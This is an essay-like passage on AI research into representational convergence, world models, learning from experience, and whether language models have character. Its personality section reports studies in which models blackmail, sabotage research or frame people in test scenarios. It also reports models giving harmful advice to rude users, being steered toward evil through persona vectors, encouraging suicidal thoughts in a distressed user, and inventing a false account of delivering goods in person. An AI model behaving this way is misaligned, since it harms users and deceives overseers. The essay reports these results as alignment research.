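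In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the measured similarity between vision and language models depends on the size of the picture collection. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, as in the original test, the score was 0.135. With 15 million, it fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match is a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Two vision models remained similar to each other as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

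Some of the apparent convergence also comes from how researchers measure it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues found that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because they are larger. After they corrected for this, models still agreed increasingly on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models looked more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on one common measure.

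Later results have been more favorable to the hypothesis. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that newer language models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, though text and image models still agree much less than two models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction inside a text-only model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. When the researchers rotated this direction into the space of a model that reads images and added it to one part of a picture, the second model reported a different object there. This shows that the shared structure affects what the models do, just as altering the board did in the Othello experiment. However, models that read images usually contain a language model themselves,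 so some of the match may come from shared training on text.

### The theorem

In October 2026, a paper presented the hypothesis as proved. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved it for networks of a kind that LeCun has long promoted, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. In the version they analyse, a network $f$ turns each input into a vector. Training takes two views $x$ and $x'$ of one scene, such as two captions that different people wrote for the same photograph, and reduces

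$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 + \Omega(f).$$

The first term pulls the two vectors together. The network could minimize this term alone by giving every input the same vector, which would be useless, so the term $\Omega$ keeps the vectors spread out.

Now suppose that one network trains only on pictures and another only on captions. The theorem states that they arrive at the same arrangement of scenes, except that one may be rotated relative to the other, under these conditions:

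1. Each picture and each caption identifies exactly one scene.
2. The training pairs link the same scenes in both media.
3. The best arrangement is unique apart from rotation.

In the proof, the first condition means that pictures and captions are just two sets of labels for the same scenes. The second means that the two networks are then solving the same problem with different labels, and the third means that they must reach the same solution.

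The proof is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the theorem's conditions. A caption like "A dog on a beach" fits many scenes. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets its conditions exactly. It doesn't cover today's language models. Balestriero and LeCun describe next-token prediction as related to their method but flawed, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author's wording as well as a subject. They estimate that the scene accounted for 80% of the content of the leading part of the caption vectors in a JEPA, and 61% after next-token prediction on captions of the same pictures.

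The paper therefore gives only qualified support to the view that scale is enough. Huh and colleagues had argued that scale would be sufficient for convergence, though not necessarily efficient. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text network with 109 million parameters that scored 0.184 on the original test, while a language model 660 times its size scored 0.154. With the same network design and texts from the same collection, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach a similar level of agreement.

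The comparison with large language models is not entirely fair, because the small network's training relied on knowing which texts described the same picture. The network received no pictures, but a program that processes images had written two of the three texts for each one. In a smaller run without that program, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The main result also uses the collection of 1,024 pairs that, according to Koepke and colleagues, tests only broad categories, although the small network kept its lead on a collection of 5,000.

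### The bet on world models

Balestriero and LeCun both work at AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta in late 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun calls language models a dead end. His company wants to build *world models* instead, systems that learn how an environment behaves and can predict what an action would do to it. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the funding for this work at $1.03 billion. The term "world model" is popular but loosely used. An article on Huxiu quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying that it has come to stand for everything present AI lacks.

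LeCun's version makes its predictions in an abstract space. Suppose a hand is about to push a glass off a table. A system that predicts video has to guess where every splinter will land, which nobody can know. A JEPA turns the present view $x$ into a vector and predicts only the vector of the later view $y$, given the action $a$:

$$\|P(f(x), a) - f(y)\|^2$$

$P$ is a second network, the *predictor*. Because the target is a vector, not a picture, training can produce vectors that leave out the splinters but keep the fact that the glass is broken. As before, something must stop all the vectors from becoming the same. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses the one whose predicted vector is closest to the goal's vector. The theorem covers only networks without a learned predictor, so it doesn't apply to this version.

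The clearest results come from V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, it could control arms in laboratories it had no recordings from, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, so it seems to have learned a good deal about how objects move from the video. This supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn physics from something other than text.

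AMI Labs has shown less. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) cites a September TechCrunch report that AMI Labs and its competitors were keeping much of their work secret. A robot arm that fails to move an object in at least one attempt out of five is not much evidence that language models are a dead end, especially as their developers can train on video and robot data too. LeCun may well be right, though, that text is a slow way to learn what happens to a falling glass.

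## Experience: how much a mind needs and whether it can be hurried

A system that watches video may learn about falling glasses sooner than one that only reads. Chiang's novella is more pessimistic, suggesting that some of what a mind needs takes years to learn whatever the material. When Ana tries to interest a company in her digient, Jax, the company objects that raising digients takes too long. Afterwards she reflects that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", so the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to acquire.

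### What "incompressible" could mean

The phrase comes from the mathematics of information. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones is highly compressible, since one line of code can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly can't be compressed much. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

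Taken literally, Ana's sentence means that no description of what Jax learned is shorter than the full record of his life. This is false of most lessons. Someone who has broken a dozen glasses doesn't need to remember each one to know that glass breaks. The same is true of language models on a larger scale. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its training text takes up about 4,200 gigabytes at three bytes a token. The model can't recite most of that text, but it learned a good deal from it.

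Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but ignores how long that program takes to run. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, but only after running for a while. The physicist Charles Bennett called an object *logically deep* if its shortest descriptions take a long time to unpack. Common sense might be deep in this way, with a short recipe whose steps nobody can skip. A faster computer could still run the steps faster, except for any that have to wait for something outside the computer.

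The sentence could also mean that the lessons can't be separated from having lived them. Chiang grants that people could copy Jax cheaply and without limit, but says each copy would still have lived a lifetime and learned how it feels to be lied to. So a new mind doesn't have to spend the twenty years itself if it is copied from one that did. Experiments can test whether the lessons can be shortened or hurried, but they can't easily test this reading, because a mind that acquired the same judgement another way would behave the same.

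Stinson uses Ana's sentence to argue against the idea that scaling leads to AGI, noting that we speak of *training* models, not teaching them. Stinson compares the process to an old-fashioned schoolroom where a pupil gets a rap on the knuckles for every wrong answer. The models' only contact with the world is through questions and answers, whereas digients play with toys and with one another, borrow a robot body, and have carers who put a lot of time into them. Stinson concludes that AGI would need several senses, the ability to act physically and socially, and something like the guided, active learning that children get.

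The schoolroom comparison fits pretraining well but the AI agents of 2026 less well, because reward training lets them try things in software and see what happens. They still have nobody like Ana, who corrects Jax one day and finds out the next week whether it helped. Her sentence isn't evidence, and in the same meeting she had argued the opposite, that once there were enough digients to form a society, people could run it at high speed and see what it produced. Chiang adds that she was far from confident in that argument.

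### Counting words and bytes

Children hear between two and seven million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a higher figure of about 50 million words by the age of five, when children handle syntax much as adults do. A large language model is trained on 20 trillion tokens or more, which is roughly 15 trillion words, or about 300,000 times the higher figure for a five-year-old.

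Yann LeCun uses a different count and finds that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision as a language model gets from its training text. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his calculation. At three bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so vision alone has delivered slightly more than 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

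The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version in which the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models. That version assumed 20 megabytes a second instead of two, and a smaller body of text.

A more serious problem is that bytes measure how much data a channel carries, not how much anyone could learn from it. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, the equivalent of 2.4 billion tokens of text, or about 24,000 long books. LeCun knows that video is repetitive and, in Le's notes, argues that this helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. That is a fair reply, but it means we should compare regularities instead of bytes, and nobody has counted them. Text is compressible too, and each sentence may already summarize much of someone's experience.

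Children born blind receive none of these 100 terabytes, yet they develop human-level minds, so the amount of visual data can't explain the difference. The calculation isn't evidence for slow learning either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old has been awake. If raw visual data were enough, that model would have learned far more about the world than any child.

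### What a model learns from a child's share

Some researchers have given models about as much experience as a child gets, or much less. Vong and colleagues trained a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings included 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking time, and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model turned each video frame and each utterance into a vector. Training moved the vectors closer together when the frame and the words occurred at the same moment, and farther apart when they didn't.

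Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the correct picture 61.6% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7%. When they shuffled the training data so that words no longer matched what the child was seeing, the model's score fell to 26.7%. People mostly mentioned the child's hand while he was playing with sand, so the model wrongly associated "hand" with sand.

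The model did much worse on clean pictures of single objects that it hadn't seen before, scoring 34.7% against CLIP's 99.4%. It had learned what "ball" looked like in one family's surroundings, and only some of that carried over. It also benefited from the child's choices of where to look and what to pick up, which were often what the adults were talking about. The model itself learned passively from the recordings and went over them many times. Vong and Brenden Lake later repeated the experiment with three children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) and found that models could learn word meanings from each of them.

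In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection, 863 hours of video from children's head cameras, and got worse results. They first measured how well speech matched what was in view, on a scale where zero means no better than random pairing. Captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the children's video scored 0.012. For example, an adult might say "put your shoes on" while the child is looking at the dog. Two standard kinds of model trained on the video scored near chance on tests of words and grammar, although they did well when trained on a similar number of captioned photographs. Children learn to talk from this sort of input, so the models must lack some way of learning from it that children have, and training them on more captioned photographs won't reveal what it is.

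Children's video is more useful for learning how objects behave. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of it, about three months of waking life. They gave the network one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and it had to fill in the rest. To find an object's edges, they moved one small patch of the object and checked what else the network predicted would move with it. The network also judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, without training on that task. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tests, though neither version learned what anything is called.

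### Grammar from a hundred million words

For text, the main evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller class. Its standard grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. People score about 90%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English entry on the 2026 leaderboard in early May scored 80.75%.

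So a model can learn most of this grammar from roughly as much language as a child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on the test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For this kind of grammar, at least, Llama's extra training text made very little difference.

Training on more text improves other abilities. On a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gets about 50%, the top score among models trained on 100 million words was 59.54 when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared. These small models also can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research suggesting that the mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who hears seven million words a year would need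 more than 250 years to reach the lower figure, yet small children often pick up a new word from a few examples.

The small models fail at some grammar, too. Children learn to turn "the cub that is sleeping is hungry" into "is the cub that is sleeping hungry?" by moving the second "is" rather than the first. Models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on questions of this kind. The kind of text they are trained on also seems to make little difference. Bazin and colleagues describe two copies of a network that got the same score on the standard test, though one was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on as many words of Wikipedia. They conclude that children and language models learn in different ways. Wilcox (2025) is more encouraging and stresses how much the models learned from so little, but agrees that they don't yet learn in a plausibly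 human way.

The gap in efficiency matters less to the scale claim when a developer has trillions of words to train on, because the model doesn't need to use them efficiently. It matters more for abilities that nobody has written trillions of words about, and for anything a model has to learn on the job from one employer or one patient.

### Twenty years in twelve hours

A person who is awake for sixteen hours a day accumulates about 117,000 waking hours in twenty years. Ten thousand copies of one AI system, running at the same time, would together accumulate as many hours in under twelve hours.

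If the copies spent those hours as shop assistants, each in a different shop, by evening they would have met a greater variety of customers than one assistant would in twenty years behind the same counter. But each copy would have had only a first day, and together they might have made the same beginner's mistake 10,000 times. A copy that talked somebody into an expensive coat wouldn't know whether the customer would return it the following week. None of the copies would have regular customers who came back because the assistant remembered something personal about them.

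Part of this is easy to repair. Developers can collect what all the copies did, train one model on it and send out 10,000 copies of the improved model the next morning. After twenty rounds, which take ten days plus the training, the system has gone through twenty stages of learning that build on one another. Reward training already works roughly like this. How much time it saves depends on how many of the lessons have to come one after another. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for dividing a job among processors, and it applies here too:

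$$T_N = T\left(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\right)$$

$T$ is the time one learner would need, $N$ the number of copies and $s$ the share of the learning that can't be divided among them. If $s$ is zero, 10,000 copies finish twenty years of learning in less than a day. If just 5% of the learning has to happen in order and at its normal pace, they need a year, and adding another million copies hardly helps.

Nobody knows the value of $s$ for common sense. For perception and grammar it seems to be low. BabyLM entrants have often presented text from simple to complex, roughly as a child's life does, but this hasn't consistently helped. Aw and colleagues' network learned about equally well from one child's recordings whether they were shuffled or roughly in order of age. But these systems only watched or read, and order should matter more when the learner's actions affect what happens next, as they do for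 the assistant and the coat.

### Experience that has been hurried

Machines have already gone through long sequences of experience in a short time. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing five games a day almost 2,700 years. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The later training games were between much stronger players than the early ones, so this was more than pooling experience. The whole sequence went quickly because a computer can play Go and determine the winner from the rules, with no outside input.

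Physical skills can be hurried as well, if the simulation is good enough. In 2018 OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand on about a hundred years of simulated practice in some 50 hours. The simulator randomly varied friction, weight and other properties so that the real world would look like one more variation. The controller could then make a real hand turn a block to show the requested face. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of DeepMind also wants AI systems to build physical intuition in virtual environments before they write formulas or code.

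Chiang's hothouse anticipated this, but his story got language almost backwards. Nobody in the story can hurry the digients through learning it, whereas real developers could hurry language more than any other part, because billions of people had already written things down.

In their 2025 essay on the "era of experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Rich Sutton argue that AI built on human data is running out of good material and can't get far beyond what people already know. They think learning from experience can overcome these limits, and they expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents will have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of short, separate conversations. They will act on the world and observe it directly. Their rewards will come from measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a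 student's exam marks, instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. They will also plan and reason from their experience, and not only in the way people do.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this approach is promising. But the essay groups together two kinds of experience that accumulate at very different speeds. A proof checker returns a result almost at once, while a health agent testing whether someone sleeps better after a month without coffee has to wait a month. Silver and Sutton recognise this, and suggest that the slowness of real-world trials may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

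### Learning that stays

An agent can benefit from a long stream of experience only if it keeps what it learns, and today's models are still weak at continual learning. Their parameters ordinarily stay fixed in use, so an agent has to rely on saved notes. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls. But any skill the agent gains from handling a hundred clients also has to fit into notes, which it must reread each time.

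The obvious remedy is to keep training the model during use, but neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*. The same parameters serve many purposes, and each training step adjusts them to fit the newest examples, which can damage older abilities. A model trained for a month only on one law firm's contracts could get worse at chemistry. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing old and new material throughout. Repetition also helps, but BabyLM now limits entrants to ten passes over their text, partly because its organisers thought dozens of repetitions were nothing like a child's experience.

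In one of the more hopeful results of 2026, Aw and colleagues' network went through a single child's recordings just once, from the earliest to the latest, and did about as well as with ordinary training. They shuffled the clips within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, and they compare the day-long shuffle to the way sleep may reorder the day's memories. (Chiang's digients also need something like sleep, and their owners can run it at high speed.) The recordings covered under two years and the network learned only about motion, depth and objects, so the result falls far short of showing that an assistant could get better at its job for ten years without forgetting the chemistry it knows.

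### Where real time still binds

A mind can't learn from the result of an action until that result is known. Programs, proofs and board games give results in seconds, which may be why AI has improved so quickly at them. Results from medicines and crops take months or years. Trust between people also takes time, partly because it depends on how someone acted when they could have acted differently, and such situations don't arise on demand.

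Developers could try to simulate people as well. BabyLM has tested a small version of this, in which a larger language model acts as teacher and corrects or scores what the small one writes. Charpentier and colleagues report that this can produce good models but is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. Better simulated people may well help more. They would still be built largely from what people have written and recorded, so a system raised among them would have trouble learning anything about people that the records leave out. The digients in Ana's sped-up society would also have trouble learning about people, since they would mostly learn about one another.

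This doesn't mean that a machine would need twenty years. Part of a human childhood is spent growing a brain and relearning what one's parents already knew, and a machine that can be copied needs to do neither. It would still need enough time for the longest chain of lessons in which each depends on the result of the one before. A teacher who tries a new way of explaining fractions in September finds out in June whether the class still understands them, and can try something better the following year. Ten thousand copies of a machine could each try a different method with a different class in the same year, but they would also have to wait until June to compare the results.

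## Personality: whether a character needs a life behind it

Twenty years of teaching may change a teacher's character as well as her skill, making her more patient or more cynical. Suppose Nadia, in her second year of teaching, read a boy's marks aloud to shame him into working, and he stopped speaking in class. She has never done it again, and when new teachers ask her why, she tells them about him. Many people think that character comes only from a history like this, and that a language model could therefore imitate a patient teacher but couldn't be one.

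Psychologists use "personality" in two senses. The first is *traits*, which are stable tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. They are usually listed as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The second, which Dan McAdams emphasises, is *narrative identity*, the story a person builds out of a remembered past and an imagined future, and then acts from. Nadia's patience is a trait, and the boy is part of her narrative identity.

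The argument that a model can't have a character goes roughly like this.

1. A character is formed by making choices that have consequences.
2. This works only if one continuing agent remembers the choices and treats them as its own.
3. A trained model has no such history.
4. So a model has at most the manner of a character.

The argument is much stronger for narrative identity than for traits. Babies differ in temperament before they have chosen anything, and twin studies attribute roughly half of the variation in adult traits to genes. But a person can't have a life story until they have lived some of it.

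### Personality tests for models

Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities. They then checked the answers for reliability and construct validity, as psychologists do with a new questionnaire. *Reliability* means that answers to questions about the same trait agree, so answers that described a model as talkative and then as withdrawn would do badly. *Construct validity* means that the scores relate to other measures as they should. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, advanced models trained to follow instructions did acceptably on both. It also reports that recent models tend to score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on darker traits such as narcissism,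 which the review attributes to unfiltered training text.

These results show less about a model's own character than they seem to. The scores varied because the researchers assigned the models different identities in the prompt. So a model can answer as many different people and keep each one coherent. A good novelist could do the same by filling in the questionnaire once for each character.

Questionnaires also measure only how a model describes itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared these descriptions with behaviour in 12 models. In one task, a model was told that good cards won points and bad cards lost them, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it judged a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. People with more self-control tend to take fewer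 risks, and more agreeable people tend to give way to others. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Han and colleagues tested whether each model's trait scores and behaviour rose and fell together over repeated runs with different instructions and settings, whereas studies of people compare different people. If a model had a perfectly steady character, its scores would vary only by chance, and that variation would not predict its behaviour. Similarly, giving one teacher the same questionnaire 27 times would not show whether patient teachers shout less. Even in people, questionnaires don't predict single actions very well. For the largest Qwen model, traits and behaviour were related in the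 same direction as in people in 82% of cases, the only result clearly better than chance. The study also left out reasoning models, which now lead the field.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. When they told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give way to the user. It is as if Nadia took a course on patience and then called herself patient, but shouted as much as before.

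### Finding a trait inside the network

Since a model's description of itself is unreliable, researchers also look for traits in the numbers inside the network. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the main method, which identifies *persona vectors*, directions in those numbers that correspond to traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues used this method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) to find out when traits form.

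To find the vector for "evil", they had a network continue texts about a character called Alex, who has found a neighbour's lost wallet. In some of the texts Alex intends harm, and in others Alex is harmless. A second model threw out continuations that were incoherent or didn't fit the intended character. The researchers then averaged the network's internal numbers at one layer over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

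$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for the evil texts and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average for the harmless ones. To test the vector, they added it to the network's numbers $h$ while the network answered neutral questions:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

$\mu$ is the typical size of the numbers at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength of the push. The answers became more evil. The method also works for other traits, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version with ten vectors that can be combined, one for each end of each Big Five trait.

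So a trait in a model can be an internal state that affects its answers to many questions, and not only a way the model describes itself. That is fairly close to what psychologists mean by a trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to copies of the open model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training. The vectors worked after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from those early copies could still steer the finished model. The evil trait appeared early, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Later training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed a trait.

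For traits, this counts against the first premise, because the model had the makings of several characters before anyone had rewarded it for a choice. A defender of the premise could answer that the people who wrote the training text made the choices. They did, but Nadia didn't choose her genes either, and nobody says that her temperament therefore belongs to her parents.

Models can pick up new traits from stories about other people's lives. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user was rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted that she disliked them, for example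 by describing her fingers pausing over the keys. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although no character had criticized spreadsheets. Models adopted more from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones.

Novels can shape people too, but reading a hundred stories scattered among 5,900 others would hardly turn Nadia against rude parents. The comparison isn't quite fair, because training changes the model's parameters directly, while reading affects a person much more gently. Still, the model's character isn't very stable if so few stories can change it.

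### How developers train a character

Companies now design their models' characters deliberately. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes one method. A developer lists the traits the model should have, and the model writes questions that would bring them out, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic also uses a constitution directly in training its model Claude. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss this 20,000-word description of Claude's values and character in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that Anthropic "is trying to build a person".

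If a trained character is real, it should show up in situations unlike those in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes a persona's values, which need to be consistent, from its behavior, which can vary with the setting, as when someone writes formally at work and casually to friends. Nadia can be strict with one class and relaxed with another, as long as she cares about the pupils in both.

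In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with older Claude models. In their fictional scenarios, an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model they started from misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

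A less similar set of conversations, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, produced the same improvement. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

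This is good evidence that a model can acquire something like a value, because it learned to give advice and then behaved better when it had to act, even though giving good advice doesn't guarantee following it, as many people show. This result differs from Han and colleagues' finding, perhaps because they changed only the prompt, while training changes the network itself.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also found narrow changes. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the test, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike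 its training. Earlier reading can also affect the outcome: Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in how to behave, but the models came away with different values because they had first read different descriptions of their intended character.

Some evidence also suggests that a model doesn't fully identify with the character it is given. In the blackmail research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas we wouldn't expect a person's honesty to depend on what they were called. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought.

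### Playing a role and having a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues argue that a conversational model plays roles, more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. The model maintains a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one in advance, and what it writes next narrows the range.

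They illustrate this with a guessing game. A model offers to think of an object, and the user asks questions that it answers with yes or no. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user has it produce the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well, because it never had one in mind. (A model that works things out in writing before it answers can avoid this by writing down its choice at the start, provided that it keeps the note.)

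One way to express the idea is with probabilities:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, c)$$

The sum is over possible characters $c$. The first factor is how likely each character is, given the text so far, and the second is how likely that character is to continue the text in a particular way.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes also express a wish to harm people. On this account, each training example makes the model more likely to simulate the kind of character who would write it.

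Suppose the probability starts at 95% for a careful assistant and 5% for a malicious one. If the careful one writes insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 60%, a single example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to about 61%. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters will nearly always write it, so the example barely changes these probabilities. The numbers are invented, but the prediction matches what researchers found. When they added such a request to the training examples, the wider hostility disappeared.

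One reply to Shanahan is that a role held steadily enough *is* a character. Nadia probably acted calm in her first term long before she felt it. If she is now calm with every class, even in bad weeks and when nobody is watching, it would be strange to say she is only playing a calm person. This reply seems right for traits, since a trait is a stable tendency, however it began.

So it matters how steadily models stay in the assistant role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activations. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the models' usual assistant, with consultants and reviewers closest to it and ghosts and bards furthest away. Requests for code or practical instructions kept the models close to the assistant, but the models drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed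 them to reflect on their own nature.

In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such failures by keeping the network's numbers within their normal range along this one direction. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which another Llama model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Today's best models are more capable than any of these and may well be steadier. But Nadia's patience would matter most to a distressed pupil, so a character that fails with such a pupil is missing something important.

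The reply to Shanahan also assumes there is nobody behind the role. An actor who plays a kind doctor every night for years may still be cruel at home. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network could be like a creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own, or more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. If the network is like the creature, we could not judge the model's character from the role, even if the role were perfectly steady.

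### Amnesia, copies and lasting memory

Narrative identity is harder to find in a model, because the stories models sometimes tell about themselves can be borrowed from human lives. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. People misremember their lives too, but Nadia's story is about a boy who existed.

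Suppose an illness wipes out Nadia's memories of particular events and leaves her unable to form new ones. She may still be patient, and still refuse to read marks aloud, without being able to say why. The psychologist Endel Tulving studied a similar real case, a man known as K.C. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. could not recall a single event from his life, yet he rated his own traits much as his mother did. Traits can survive without the memories, so the second premise is too strong for them.

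A defender of the argument can say that Nadia's choices formed her patience whether or not she remembers them, but a past that the model can't recall also formed the model. Its attempts in reward training had consequences of a sort, so the third premise isn't quite true either, though those consequences were limited. A low score didn't make a boy stop speaking, and nobody was there to forgive the model or hold it responsible.

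Other people can also keep part of Nadia's story for her. Her family can tell her about the boy, and if he visits her as a grown man, he can still forgive her, because she is the one who did it, even though she has forgotten. With copying, it is much less clear who did it.

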